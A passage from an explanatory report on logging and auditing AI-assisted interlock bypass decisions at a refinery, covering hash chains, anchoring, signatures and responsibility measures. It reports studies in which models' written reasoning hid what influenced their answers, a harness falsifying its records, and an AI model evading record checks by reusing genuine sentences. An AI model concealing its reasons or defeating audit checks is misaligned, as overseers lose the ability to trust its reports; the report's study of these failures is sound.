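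A vendor may also update a hosted model, its hidden instructions or its safety filters while keeping the product name. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou asked two versions of GPT-4, released three months apart, whether numbers were prime. Accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. An investigator who tested only the later version would have greatly underestimated the earlier one's accuracy on this task.

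A plant can prevent most unannounced changes to the model by pinning the version, which means contracting for one dated release. This works only until the vendor retires that release, and an accident inquiry can easily last longer than a model stays on sale. A plant that runs an open model on its own computers can archive the model and the software around it, but it then has to maintain both and may have to accept a weaker model than the best hosted ones.

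The log should keep the passages and values that the model actually received, in the order it received them, because repeating the retrieval later may return different material even if the model hasn't changed. Someone may have revised a procedure, or added maintenance records that push an older one out of the top six search results. Sensor readings may also differ, because many plant databases compress old readings and fill in the gaps when someone retrieves them.

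Fatouros and colleagues prefer to store references to sensitive evidence instead of copies, where feasible, so that confidential data doesn't spread. That suits a plant only if its archive keeps every revision. Otherwise, once Procedure 14 is revised, a link to it no longer leads to the text as it stood when the decision was made.

Storing the full output is the cheapest remedy, and every plant should do it. The log then shows what the AI adviser recommended, whatever happens to the model afterwards. But investigators can't use the log to answer questions that nobody asked on the night, such as whether the diagnosis would have changed if the model had seen the fuel use. To answer those, they need to run a working copy of the model many times.

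### Why a model's explanation is weak evidence of its cause

The AI adviser's reply will probably include reasons, for example that a slow, steady decline is typical of a drifting transmitter. The log should keep these reasons because the signatories read them and may have relied on them. However, the reasons may not be what produced the diagnosis. A language model generates its explanation the same way as the rest of its text, with no guarantee that the explanation matches the calculation behind the answer.

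Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59 (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). One part of the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another computed the last digit. When the model was asked how it got the answer, its reply instead described the method children learn at school, adding the ones and carrying the 1.

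*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Yanda Chen and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers gave them multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Claude's reasoning was longer on average when it left the hint out, so a detailed explanation is not evidence that the model has disclosed what influenced its answer.

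In the furnace case, the AI system could base its diagnosis on a technician's old note that "this transmitter always drifts" but discuss only the shape of the trend in its reply. Both signatories would then believe that the sensor data supported the diagnosis more strongly than it did.

Planted hints are artificial, and ordinary questions produce the problem much less often. Arcuschin and colleagues, in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), asked models to compare two things, then reversed the question. An inconsistent model would agree both that A was larger than B and that B was larger than A, with plausible reasons each time. GPT-4o-mini did this on 13% of question pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when allowed to reason at length, on only 0.04%. These results are reassuring about consistency but less so about what causes the answers, because a model can give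 the same answer every time for a reason it never states.

Written reasoning can also be useful evidence even when it is incomplete. *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), by Guan and colleagues at OpenAI, found that reading a model's reasoning was a better way to detect misbehaviour than watching only its actions and final answers, and that longer reasoning generally helped. A plant should log the reasoning if the vendor supplies it, though some vendors have given customers only a summary. All the models in these studies are now at least a generation old, so the studies' percentages do not transfer to a current AI adviser, which would need its own tests.

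Investigators can get better evidence of what led the model to its diagnosis by changing the input. They could run the archived model 20 times with the technician's note and 20 times without it. If it diagnoses drift in 19 runs with the note and 7 without, the note had a large influence, whatever the reply said. This test identifies one influence at a time, and investigators must first suspect the note. That is another reason to log everything the model received, including the parts that looked irrelevant.

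### What the log costs

The log needs little storage if the plant is selective about what it records. Readings from 500 sensors, taken once a minute for 24 hours at 16 bytes each, take up about 12 megabytes. With text and a few screen images, the entry for one bypass might reach 15 megabytes, so entries for 1,000 bypasses would fit on a memory stick. Recording the same sensors every second would multiply the readings by 60, and most of the extra data would be useless for a fault that develops over 16 hours. The interlock's own event record needs much finer timing than the rest, because that detail might be essential for a fault that develops in 30 seconds.

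People's time is scarcer. The entry above requires four short written judgements, two from each signatory. At two minutes per judgement, 1,000 bypasses would take about 133 hours. Software can and should fill in nearly everything else, because a supervisor can't watch the furnace while copying version numbers.

The plant's staff won't choose the right fields at the first attempt. ISO/IEC acknowledges in its draft that developers can't fully know what is important to log until a system is running. A simple way to find missing fields is to ask an engineer who wasn't there to explain an old decision from its log entry, and note where they have to guess.

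One problem with free text is that people reuse it. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp et al., 2022) reports that half of the text in about 100 million clinical notes from one American health system duplicated earlier notes about the same patient. An engineer approving a familiar bypass could just as easily paste last month's reason, so the form should leave the judgement fields blank every time. A pasted measurement is easier to catch because an old value would contradict the sensor record.

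People also write differently when they expect somebody to read the result. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the experiments and found that people tend to think more self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to an audience whose views they don't know. If they know what the audience wants, they shift their opinions towards that. If they have already committed themselves, they mostly defend what they did.

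This favours asking for a judgement before the advice appears, and giving the review to someone with no known preference for keeping the furnace running. If managers complain about every shutdown, people will soon stop writing "could be the strainer" in the first-judgement field, even if they still think it.

To protect candour, American law bars the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents, from releasing cockpit voice recordings to the public, although the board publishes the relevant parts of the transcript. A refinery could likewise promise not to use honest doubts in a decision log for discipline, but its promise would not bind a court or a regulator. Staff who understand this may make the decision by telephone and then log a tidied version. Recording the control room's telephone line would capture some of those conversations, but only until staff switched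 to their own phones.

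## How a log is protected, and what protection does not prove

After a fire, the supervisor, the site manager or the AI vendor may each have a reason to change the decision log's entries about the bypass. A log is tamper-evident if someone can detect a later alteration, even if nothing prevented it. Making a log tamper-evident takes few resources, but it protects only what someone originally recorded.

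### A hash chain with three entries

A hash function turns any text or file into a short number, called its hash. The same input always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 256-bit number, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

In a hash chain, software computes each entry's hash from the entry and the previous entry's hash. Suppose that on another night the bypass of furnace A began at 03:35, but the engineer didn't approve it until 03:41. The supervisor later changes the approval time to 03:31 so that the approval appears to have come before the bypass.

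For example, a toy hash function simple enough for a pocket calculator could take the entry's time as a number (03:41 becomes 341), add the previous hash, square the total, and keep the remainder after dividing by 9,973. The first entry has no previous hash, so the function would add 0.

| Entry | Original hash | Hash after changing 03:41 to 03:31 |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer approves, 03:41 | 6578 | 9831 |
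| Technician tests new transmitter, 05:02 | 2102 | 9924 |
| Technician removes bypass, 05:10 | 1012 | 3088 |

If the supervisor changes only the time, the first entry no longer matches its stored hash, 6578. Replacing that hash with 9831 causes a mismatch in the second entry, because its hash, 2102, was computed using 6578. Replacing 2102 then causes a mismatch in the third entry.

The supervisor can still hide the change by recomputing all three hashes, since nothing in a plain hash chain is secret. Even a long chain can be recomputed quickly. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) describes an open-source library that chains the steps of AI-assisted work. The library took about 39 microseconds per event to record a chain of 100,000 events. At that speed, a forger could rebuild the whole chain in about four seconds.

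### Outside witnesses, signatures and Merkle trees

The remedy, known as anchoring, is to give the latest hash to somebody outside the plant's control. If the regulator received 1012 at 05:10, a forged chain that ends in 3088 won't match. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points to an existing standard for trusted timestamps, and warns that an append-only log kept on the operator's own systems still requires trust in the operator.

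A digital signature also helps protect the log. The signer uses a private key to compute the signature from the log's latest hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. An intruder without the private key can't sign a rebuilt chain, but if the plant holds the key, its own staff may be able to.

A Merkle tree lets an investigator verify one log entry among a million without seeing the rest. Software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash, the root, remains. A million entries need 20 rounds of pairing, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. To prove that an entry belongs to the tree, the plant supplies the entry and 20 hashes, one from each round, and the investigator recomputes the root. With SHA-256, those 20 hashes take 640 bytes.

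*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes software that chains an AI agent's actions, builds a Merkle tree for each batch and publishes a hash for each batch on a public blockchain. The software added about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. Publishing the hashes for 100,000 events in batches of 100 cost $2.30. The paper recommends a public blockchain only when the parties haven't agreed on a neutral witness. A refinery and its regulator can agree on a timestamping service in advance, which is simpler than using a blockchain.

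The plant also has to decide how often to anchor the log, because someone who controls the log can rewrite everything since the last anchor. With 1,000 bypasses a year and 13 entries for each, as in the furnace example, a plant writes about 36 entries a day. Anchoring once every 100 entries would leave up to almost three days of entries open to rewriting. Anchoring after every signature avoids this with little extra work.

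A plant can erase old personal data from a hash-chained log without breaking the chain if the log system computes each entry's hash from a hash of the content instead of the content itself. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes an access-control system for AI agents that does this.

### Integrity, completeness, durability and truth

A valid hash chain is evidence only of a log's integrity, which means that nobody has altered the entries since the software wrote them. It is not evidence that the log contains every event that belongs in it (completeness), that the entries would survive a crash or a fire (durability), or that they match what happened (truth).

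In 2,000 trials, Nakrani edited, reordered, deleted or inserted log events, and the software detected every change. Checking 100,000 events took 1.21 seconds. As Nakrani acknowledges, this detection result follows from how hash chains work, so the trials mainly show that the code has no obvious bugs. Nakrani doesn't say whether any of the 500 deletions removed the final event, which would break no later link.

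The simplest way to defeat a hash chain is to delete entries from the end of the log. If someone removes the third entry from the table above, the first two still match their hashes. A supervisor could delete an engineer's refusal this way while it is still the latest entry. *BioFirewall* (2026), a proposal for screening AI-assisted genome design, recommends storing the latest hash and the number of entries separately from the log, because otherwise a check of the chain cannot detect that entries are missing from the end. *PerceptFence* (Negi and Beshane, 2026) reports that its own chain check accepts even an empty log.

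An event that nobody logs leaves no gap in the decision log. If a technician bypasses the furnace interlock with a key and never opens the form, every entry in the log can still be valid. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that their recorder is not meant to guarantee completeness.

A hash chain also preserves false statements. Suppose the engineer never leaves the house but writes that a clamp-on meter read 98. The software will still hash and anchor that entry. Anchoring does make any later change to the entry detectable, which may help an investigator who finds that the meter was in a locked store all night.

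### When a record may be acknowledged

Durability depends on when the software confirms that it has saved an entry. A computer usually holds new data in memory for a moment before writing it to disk, and a power failure during that moment erases the data. If the software confirms the second signature before writing it to disk, the bypass could begin and a power failure could then erase the record of its approval.

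*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes a prototype that issues a signed receipt for each decision by an automated policy check. Each receipt has a true-or-false field for whether the record had reached storage. Issuing a receipt took a median of 141.9 microseconds without waiting for storage and 16.0 milliseconds with the wait, about 113 times as long. The delay matters to a service handling thousands of requests a second, but not to a plant with hours to decide on a bypass. The control system should therefore release a bypass only after receiving confirmation from the log that both approvals are in storage.

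Even then, the record is on only one machine, and Beshane's guarantee assumes that its storage works as documented. A fire that destroys the furnace could also destroy a server in the nearest control building, so the plant should wait until a second building has a copy.

Beshane says the prototype replaces an earlier version whose released software did not reproduce the published performance claims. That is a good reason to be cautious about the rest of this research. These 2026 papers are preprints, and Nakrani, Beshane, and Bindschaedler and colleagues each measured only their own software and did not test it in a plant.

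### A record from a second source

The best evidence on whether a log is complete and true comes from *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI coding agents. A program called a harness runs each agent, passes messages to and from the model, and writes the record of what happened. The researchers gave one harness a hash chain and then made it falsify its own record. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never wrote. The hash chain was valid in all 28 runs.

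The researchers also kept a separate ledger of the messages between the harness and the model, and of the programs the agent ran. They checked the harness's record against this ledger for omissions (entries only in the ledger) and for fabrications or rewrites (entries only in the record). The comparison exposed all 28 false records. In a stricter test, with the comparison rules fixed before the runs, it caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

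Careful reading was an unreliable way to detect altered records. One AI model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the unaltered ones. Another flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the unaltered ones. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the unaltered ones. A manager who checks old bypass entries by reading them will probably miss a skilful alteration.

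Records can also be unintentionally incomplete. Dai and colleagues found that an unmodified coding agent, SWE-agent, left some of the model's requests to use tools out of its records in 19 of 28 runs. But they tested only short programming tasks, and matching exact text is easier than checking an engineer's reasons for approving a bypass.

Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that a log alone can't prove that it is complete. If two people approved every logged bypass at the refinery in March, but somebody made another bypass without logging it, the plant's log would look the same as if the unlogged bypass had never happened. For an auditor who reads only that log, no sound test can confirm that two people approved every bypass. Signatures and anchors don't change this, because the missing event was never in the log.

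They propose settling four things before looking at any evidence: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. At the refinery, the claim "two people approve every bypass" might become "during March, every bypass of furnace A's low-flow interlock had two approvals before it began, under version 3 of the procedure". The records would be the decision log and the SIS event record.

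Suppose the SIS recorded 41 bypasses in March and the decision log contains approvals for 40. If the approval records are complete, the claim is false. If the log server lost an hour of data around the time of the unmatched bypass, the auditor can't tell whether the claim is false, and should report which record is missing. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented case about an AI agent sending emails. They have not tested the method, and they say the case measures nothing.

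### Comparing the decision log with the safety system

A plant can use the SIS event record as a second source to check the decision log. A program can compare the two every night and report any bypass without two earlier approvals. Each approval should match only one bypass, or the same approval could be reused to cover several. Dai and colleagues found a similar weakness when they asked an AI model to evade their checks. All 35 attempts that reused a genuine sentence succeeded before the researchers limited each sentence to one match.

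The two records must also be independent. If one engineer can edit both, or the decision log copies its activation time from the bypass form, agreement between them is little evidence that they are accurate. *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018), FDA's guidance for drug manufacturers, recommends giving administrator rights to people who are not responsible for the content of the records.

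The SIS record can also miss a bypass. If a technician wires a false normal signal into the flow input, the SIS will record a healthy input. A program could check the flow data for this, since a real reading fluctuates slightly and a fake one may be perfectly flat.

Clocks need the same protection as log entries, because someone who sets a clock back can make a late approval look early. The plant should therefore synchronise the clocks and have each system record every clock adjustment. If the two clocks could still differ by two seconds, the program should treat the order of an approval and an activation one second apart as unresolved.

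The plant must also send the SIS record to the log without giving attackers a path into the SIS. A one-way link, often called a data diode, can do this with an optical transmitter on the SIS side and only a receiver on the log side. Because the log side has no way to request a lost message, the SIS side should send each message more than once and number the messages so that a gap reveals a loss.

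A one-way link also prevents the approval software from sending the SIS confirmation that both people have signed. To enforce the two-signature rule technically, a plant needs a separate, narrow route for that confirmation, such as a single hard-wired permission signal. Alternatively, both signatories could use the SIS's own panel.

### When the log is unavailable

Beshane's prototype stops accepting decisions if it can't write a record, which matches the rule that no bypass should start while the log is down. But a log failure should never prevent anyone from ending a bypass. If the server fails at 04:30 while furnace A is in bypass, the technician must still be able to restore the interlock at 05:10.

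The emergency exception for preventing injury also needs to work without the log, and numbered paper forms are a reasonable backup. FDA suggests issuing blank forms in numbered sets, accounting for all of them afterwards and keeping any spoiled ones. When staff copy an emergency form into the log, they should enter both the time of the decision and the time of copying, and keep the original form.

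If the log fails often, every refusal risks a shutdown, and staff will look for ways around it. A second log server costs much less than an unplanned furnace trip.

### What ties a signature to a person

The log can name the engineer correctly only if nobody else can sign as the engineer. The US regulation 21 CFR Part 11 has detailed rules on this for companies that the FDA regulates, such as drug manufacturers. It does not apply to a refinery, but its requirements, given in full in eCFR's *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997), would work well there.

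| Part 11 requirement | Applied to the engineer's approval at 03:27 |
|---|---|
| Each signature belongs to one person, whose identity the company has verified | The engineer has a personal account, and nobody inherits it when the engineer leaves |
| A signature without biometrics uses at least two components, such as an ID code and a password | The engineer presents a card and enters a PIN |
| The signed record gives the signer's name, the time and the meaning of the signature | "Approved as second signatory", with the name and 03:27 |
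| Nobody can move a signature to another record by ordinary means | The signature covers furnace A and four hours, so changing the form to eight hours invalidates it |
| An audit trail records changes without obscuring earlier entries | The refusal at 03:22 stays in the log |
| The system enforces the order of steps where appropriate | The bypass can't begin before 03:27 |

Part 11 also requires all the signature components for the first signature in a continuous session, and at least one component that only the signer can use for each later signature. The engineer who refused at 03:22 could therefore approve at 03:27 with only the PIN. Requiring the PIN each time prevents a colleague from approving a bypass on a screen the engineer left unlocked.

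A card alone is weak evidence of who signed, because colleagues can borrow it. Part 11 requires that using someone else's signature take at least two people working together. This rules out a system that accepts the card alone, but an engineer can still give a colleague both the card and the PIN. Companies must also deactivate lost cards and urgently report attempts at unauthorised use.

According to FDA's guidance, a shared login can't identify a unique individual. The guidance allows shared read-only accounts for viewing data, but not for a second person's review. A control room can therefore use one shared read-only account to watch the furnace, as long as each signatory signs with a personal account. In the email example by Zhao and colleagues, a shared account made it impossible to tell whether the AI agent or a person had sent one of the messages.

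People share logins for ordinary reasons. In *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use*, a hospital interview study, most staff denied sharing logins, but five members of the support team said it happened. Interviewees mostly blamed having too little time or no computer nearby. One physician imagined a busy colleague who gets a call about a prescription and says, "Just fix it, I'm busy".

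An engineer woken at night could easily give the supervisor their password over the phone. The log would then contain two valid signatures made by one person. A secure tablet at home makes this less tempting, because the engineer can sign without driving in. The plant can also compare signatures with other records. If the engineer's approval came from a control room computer while the gate record shows the engineer off site, somebody else probably signed.

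## How a decision can be divided between a person and a model

A log can prove that the supervisor and the engineer both signed for the bypass of furnace A, but it may not show how much of the decision was theirs and how much was the AI adviser's. Each may have reached the diagnosis alone, weighed the adviser's diagnosis against other evidence, or agreed with it because it was on the screen.

Role responsibility is the set of duties an organisation assigns to a person, who must answer for them. Causal responsibility is how much the person's own judgement contributed to the outcome. The bypass procedure gives the engineer the same role responsibility every night, but the engineer's causal responsibility varies. It is large when a clamp-on meter reading changes the decision, and may be close to zero when the engineer reads only a summary before tapping "approve".

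*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) gives two reasons why the two kinds of responsibility do not always match. A person may have a duty without the authority to carry it out. A person may also have full authority but rarely affect the result, because the automation is more accurate or supplies all the evidence.

### Measuring a person's share with entropy

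Douer and Meyer's ResQu measure quantifies how much of a decision comes from the supervisor rather than the AI adviser. It is based on how well the adviser's recommendation alone predicts what the supervisor decides. The supervisor contributes nothing if the recommendation always predicts the decision, and everything if it doesn't help predict it at all. Between these extremes, the supervisor's share is larger when the recommendation is a weaker predictor.

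The measure uses entropy, which is the amount of uncertainty about something, in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. For a yes-or-no decision where "yes" has probability p, the entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p). If X is the person's action and Y is the system's classification, then

Resp(X) = H(X|Y) / H(X)

where H(X) is the uncertainty about the action and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the classification is known. The result runs from 0, when the advice completely determines the action, to 1, when the two are unrelated.

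### The operator at the cheese factory

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applies the measure to a dairy in Israel with 30 milk tanks. A sensor on each tank alerts the control room when the tank is empty, and the operator then presses a button that flushes the tank with detergent. About once a month, one of the sensors short-circuits and signals that a tank is empty when it still contains milk.

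Each tank also produces 4.8 genuine alerts a day, so any given alert has a 0.99975 probability of being true. The operators estimated that, without the sensor, they could judge a tank's state correctly nine times in ten by remembering when they last filled it.

Flushing a tank that still has milk in it costs 5,040 shekels on average. Climbing up to look inside takes 15 minutes, and if the alert was correct, the delay costs 750 shekels. Even if the operator thinks the tank is full when an alert arrives, the sensor is so reliable that the tank is still 99.775% likely to be empty. Checking therefore has an expected cost of about 748 shekels, and flushing without checking about 11, so the best policy is to comply with every alert. Under that policy the alert completely determines the action, so H(X|Y) and the operator's causal responsibility are both zero.

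Douer and colleagues then showed three scenarios to five people at the dairy: an operator, a shift supervisor, a production worker, the quality manager and the finance chief. In one scenario, an operator complied with a false alert and the dairy lost 10,000 shekels' worth of milk. The operator who answered the questionnaire thought the colleague had acted mostly correctly and bore little responsibility. The other four blamed the colleague heavily, and the supervisor held the colleague fully responsible.

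In another scenario the operator doubted an alert and went to check, but the tank was empty. Most of the five approved of the check, although it departs from the best policy. Three of them still held the operator responsible for the 750-shekel delay.

Five managers are far too few to show how managers in general assign blame, and the paper calls their answers anecdotal. It compares their view to the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to blame a person's character for what the situation explains.

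The managers may have had a better case than the calculation suggests. In the scenario with the large loss, the supervisor had filled the tank half an hour earlier and was away from the control room. A full tank usually lasts four hours. The supervisor who answered the questionnaire said the operator could have called to ask, an option the calculation leaves out.

With the dairy's costs, checking is worthwhile when the chance that an alert is false exceeds 750 / 5,790, or about 13%. Without other evidence, that chance is one in 4,000, so the operator would need evidence about 600 times as likely with a full tank as with an empty one. Evidence from an operator's ordinary memory, which is right nine times in ten, is only 9 times as likely. Learning that somebody filled the tank half an hour ago could plausibly reach 600, so zero may be the right answer for an average alert but not on a morning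 when the operator has learned this.

### What 95% agreement means

Most signatories will override the AI adviser occasionally. Suppose it recommends a bypass for half of all requests and a refusal for the other half, and the supervisor agrees with 95% of each. H(X) is then 1 bit, and

H(X|Y) = −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29

so the supervisor's causal responsibility is about 0.29. At 99% agreement it drops to about 0.08, and at 80% it is 0.72. These figures are shares of uncertainty, not shares of decisions. The supervisor who scores 0.29 departed from the advice in only one case in twenty.

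To calculate H(X|Y) from a log, a plant can count how often each pair of advice and decision occurs, find the entropy of the pairs, H(X,Y), and subtract H(Y). The dairy paper has a misprint at this step and subtracts H(X) instead. Both versions give the same answer on balanced data, so a plant that tested its software only on such data would not notice the mistake.

The plant also has to include requests where the AI adviser recommended refusal. If the data contain only recommendations to bypass, Y never varies, so knowing it removes no uncertainty about the person's decision. Anyone who refused even one of 1,000 requests would then score 1, the maximum.

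### Adding a second signatory

Douer and Meyer's formula covers one person but can be extended to two. This extension is only an illustration, and nobody has tested it on real signatories. Let Y be the AI's advice, X₁ the supervisor's decision, and Z whether the bypass goes ahead. The engineer's share is the uncertainty about Z that remains once the advice and the supervisor's decision are known, H(Z|Y,X₁), divided by the total uncertainty, H(Z). The supervisor's share is the reduction in uncertainty from learning X₁ after Y, also divided by H(Z). The rest is the AI adviser's share.

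Suppose the supervisor agrees with the advice 95% of the time, as before, and either the supervisor or the engineer can stop the bypass by refusing it. When the supervisor approves a bypass against the advice, the engineer also approves it half the time. The table compares two cases, in which the engineer refuses 1% or 10% of the requests that both the AI adviser and the supervisor support.

| Share of the uncertainty about the outcome | Engineer refuses 1% | Engineer refuses 10% |
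|---|---|---|
| AI adviser | 75% | 61% |
| Supervisor | 18% | 14% |
| Engineer | 6% | 25% |

The engineer who refuses 1% has the same signature, training and authority as the other engineer, but contributes about a quarter as much. The table doesn't show whether the extra refusals were right.

Because of the order of the calculation, the AI adviser gets credit for everything its advice predicts, including decisions the supervisor would have made without it. Suppose a supervisor and an AI adviser diagnose the same faults without seeing each other's answers, and each is right 99% of the time. They will agree on about 98% of cases, and the formula will give the supervisor a causal responsibility of only 0.14, although the advice influenced none of the supervisor's decisions.

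### What the measure rewards and leaves out

Random disagreement also raises the causal responsibility score. A supervisor who overrides 5% of recommendations at random scores 0.29, the same as one who overrides 5% and catches the AI adviser's worst mistakes. A supervisor who decides every request by coin toss scores 1. A plant that used the score as a target would therefore encourage its signatories to refuse sound bypasses. The plant should consider the score only alongside a count of how many overrides turned out to be right.

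The measure also doesn't account for who chose the system. The AI adviser's 75% in the table is a statistical share, and a model can't be held accountable for it. That share reflects the choices of the vendor that trained the model, the manager who bought it, and whoever decided not to give it fuel data. If the manager replaces the model with a much better one, the signatories' shares will fall even if their work doesn't change.

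Finally, the measure is an average over many decisions, so it can't show who was responsible for a particular one. After a fire, an investigator may learn that the engineer's usual share is 6%, but the engineer's share of the decision that night could have been any percentage.

Douer and Meyer later proposed a way to analyse a single event, in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023). It compares three estimates of the chance that a danger is real. One uses only the system's output, one uses only what the person observed, and one combines them as a perfectly rational person would. The person's share of the information is

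D(combined, system only) / [D(combined, system only) + D(combined, person only)]

where D is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how different two probability distributions are. In their example, the system raises an alarm that by itself implies a 72% chance of a real signal. The person's own observation implies 1%, and the two combined imply 8%. The combined estimate is much closer to the person's, so the person's share is 79%.

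The person in the example ignores the alarm, and the signal turns out to be real. Douer and Meyer separately calculate how reasonable the choice was by comparing its expected value with that of the best available choice. Ignoring the alarm was entirely reasonable, even though it would go wrong 8% of the time. Keeping these two results separate is useful because a person can supply most of the information behind a bad outcome without having decided badly.

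This method needs error rates for both the system and the person, which a refinery with only a few known misdiagnoses won't have. It also assumes that the person combined the evidence perfectly, but the students in the life-support experiment described earlier often opened the right readings without taking them in.

The original measure is more useful before a plant buys an AI adviser. Douer and Meyer calculate that a rational person's share falls below 20% when an automated aid has the same priorities as the person and is more than twice as good at telling real signals from noise. Such a plant can expect its signatures to become almost a formality unless the signatories have evidence the AI adviser doesn't have.

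### Predicted, measured and felt responsibility

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested whether people behave as the formula predicts. Sixty students played quality inspectors who had to reject rectangles that probably came from a "defective" group, which were taller on average. An automated aid showed red or green for each rectangle. The researchers varied the aid's accuracy and how hard the rectangles were to tell apart. Participants had 50 practice trials with each aid, then 50 that counted.

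| Person's best accuracy alone | Aid's accuracy | Predicted responsibility | Measured responsibility | Felt responsibility (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | 69% | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| 69% | 87% | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| 87% | 69% | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| 87% | 87% | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The prediction failed badly only when a weak inspector had a strong aid. Those participants should have followed the aid nearly all the time, but they overestimated their own ability and overrode it much more often. They were less accurate than the aid would have been alone. Their measured responsibility was almost four times the predicted figure because the measure counts random disagreement with the aid as responsibility, even when it only adds errors.

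In a second experiment, 30 students did the harder task with two aids of equal sensitivity. One was set to match the students' priorities. The other was set to put avoiding missed defects above almost everything else, so it showed red far more often. Measured responsibility was 43% with the matching aid and 85% with the other, compared with predictions of 12% and 73%. By the same logic, signatories who put safety first will contribute more to the decision if the vendor has tuned the AI adviser to avoid shutdowns, because they will have more reason to overrule it.

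Across the six conditions in the two experiments, the correlation between predicted and measured responsibility was 0.98, and the correlation between measured and felt responsibility was 0.94. Both were calculated from six group averages, so they do not show that an individual's account is accurate. Participants' sense of responsibility depended more on how good they thought the aid was than on how much they had contributed. An engineer who says after a fire that the AI adviser made the decision may mostly be expressing a high opinion of the adviser.

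According to the dairy paper, this laboratory work also found that people tend to assign more responsibility to others than to themselves. But the laboratory paper reports that participants rated another person's responsibility much like their own once Douer and Meyer put the ratings on a common scale. The evidence that onlookers blame operators too much therefore comes mainly from the five people at the dairy.

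### What would have happened otherwise

Causal responsibility can also mean making a difference to the outcome. An action is pivotal if the outcome would not have happened without it. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) describes this test as one established approach. Douer and Meyer discuss an older formula as a rival to their own. It gives each person a responsibility of 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes that would make that person's action pivotal.

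If a bypass needs two approvals, either signatory could have stopped it, so N is 0 and each has a responsibility of 1. If one approval had been enough and both people signed, each would have a responsibility of 1/2. When both approvals are needed, the engineer who refuses only 1% of supported requests has a 6% share by the entropy calculation but full responsibility by the pivotal test. The results differ because the entropy calculation measures what the engineer usually adds to the decision, and the pivotal test measures what the engineer had the power to prevent. A second signature is required to give someone that power, so a low entropy share is a poor excuse for not using it.

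Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) allow for degrees between these extremes in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*. They represent a decision as a causal model, a set of equations in which each variable depends on the ones that influence it. They then change one action and compare the probability of harm. The blame for doing a when a′ was possible is

max{0, P(harm | a) − P(harm | a′)}

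so nobody gets blame for an action that left the risk unchanged or reduced it.

In the earlier example of 1,000 recommendations, 4.8 wrong bypasses went ahead when the engineer relied on the same evidence as everyone else, and 1.0 went ahead when the engineer used a separate flow measurement. If "harm" means that a wrong bypass goes ahead, the engineer's degree of blame for approving without the measurement is the difference between the two probabilities of harm, 0.0048 − 0.0010 = 0.0038.

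The formula also covers people who were not there that night, including those who chose the system, whom the entropy measure leaves out. Suppose a manager decided not to connect the fuel data to the AI adviser, and the connection would have cut its wrong recommendations from 20 to 5 per 1,000. If the signatories caught the same proportion as before, 1.2 per 1,000 would get through instead of 4.8, so the manager's degree of blame is the difference, 0.0036.

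The two figures add up to more than the total risk of 0.0048 because either change would have prevented many of the same errors. Degrees of blame are therefore not shares of a fixed total, and the engineer can't reduce the figure of 0.0038 by blaming the manager.

The amount of blame depends heavily on which alternative the decision is compared with. If the alternative is to refuse every bypass, every approval is blameworthy, but a plant that refused them all could never test an interlock without a shutdown. Qi and colleagues therefore multiply the blame by a discount between 0 and 1 that reflects the costs of the two actions. They don't specify the size of the discount, so whoever sets it largely determines the result.

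They also ask what each party could be expected to know. In their medical example, a weak neural network checks chest X-rays for pneumonia and passes uncertain cases to a "doctor", which is a stronger network. The combination made 158 errors. In 156 of them the doctor never saw the image; it would have been right in 73 of these cases and wrong in the other 83. In the remaining 2 errors, the doctor saw the image and got it wrong.

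Qi and colleagues hold the human responsible only for the last 2. They assign the rest to the AI system and to whoever designed its rule for asking for help. For the 83, this assignment is no longer a claim about cause, since asking for help would have changed nothing. They argue that a responsible system should have asked anyway. By the same argument, an AI adviser at the refinery with no strainer data should have said so, even on a night when both signatories would have ignored the warning.

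Qi and colleagues could run the stronger network on every image to see what the "doctor" would have done. An investigator can't do the same with an engineer, and has to estimate what the engineer would have done from past cases, test requests or testimony. Qi and colleagues also leave sequential decisions for future work, and two signatures given one after the other are a sequential decision.

### How far the advice moved a judgement

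If a person gives a numerical estimate before and after seeing advice, a simple ratio shows how far the advice moved it:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

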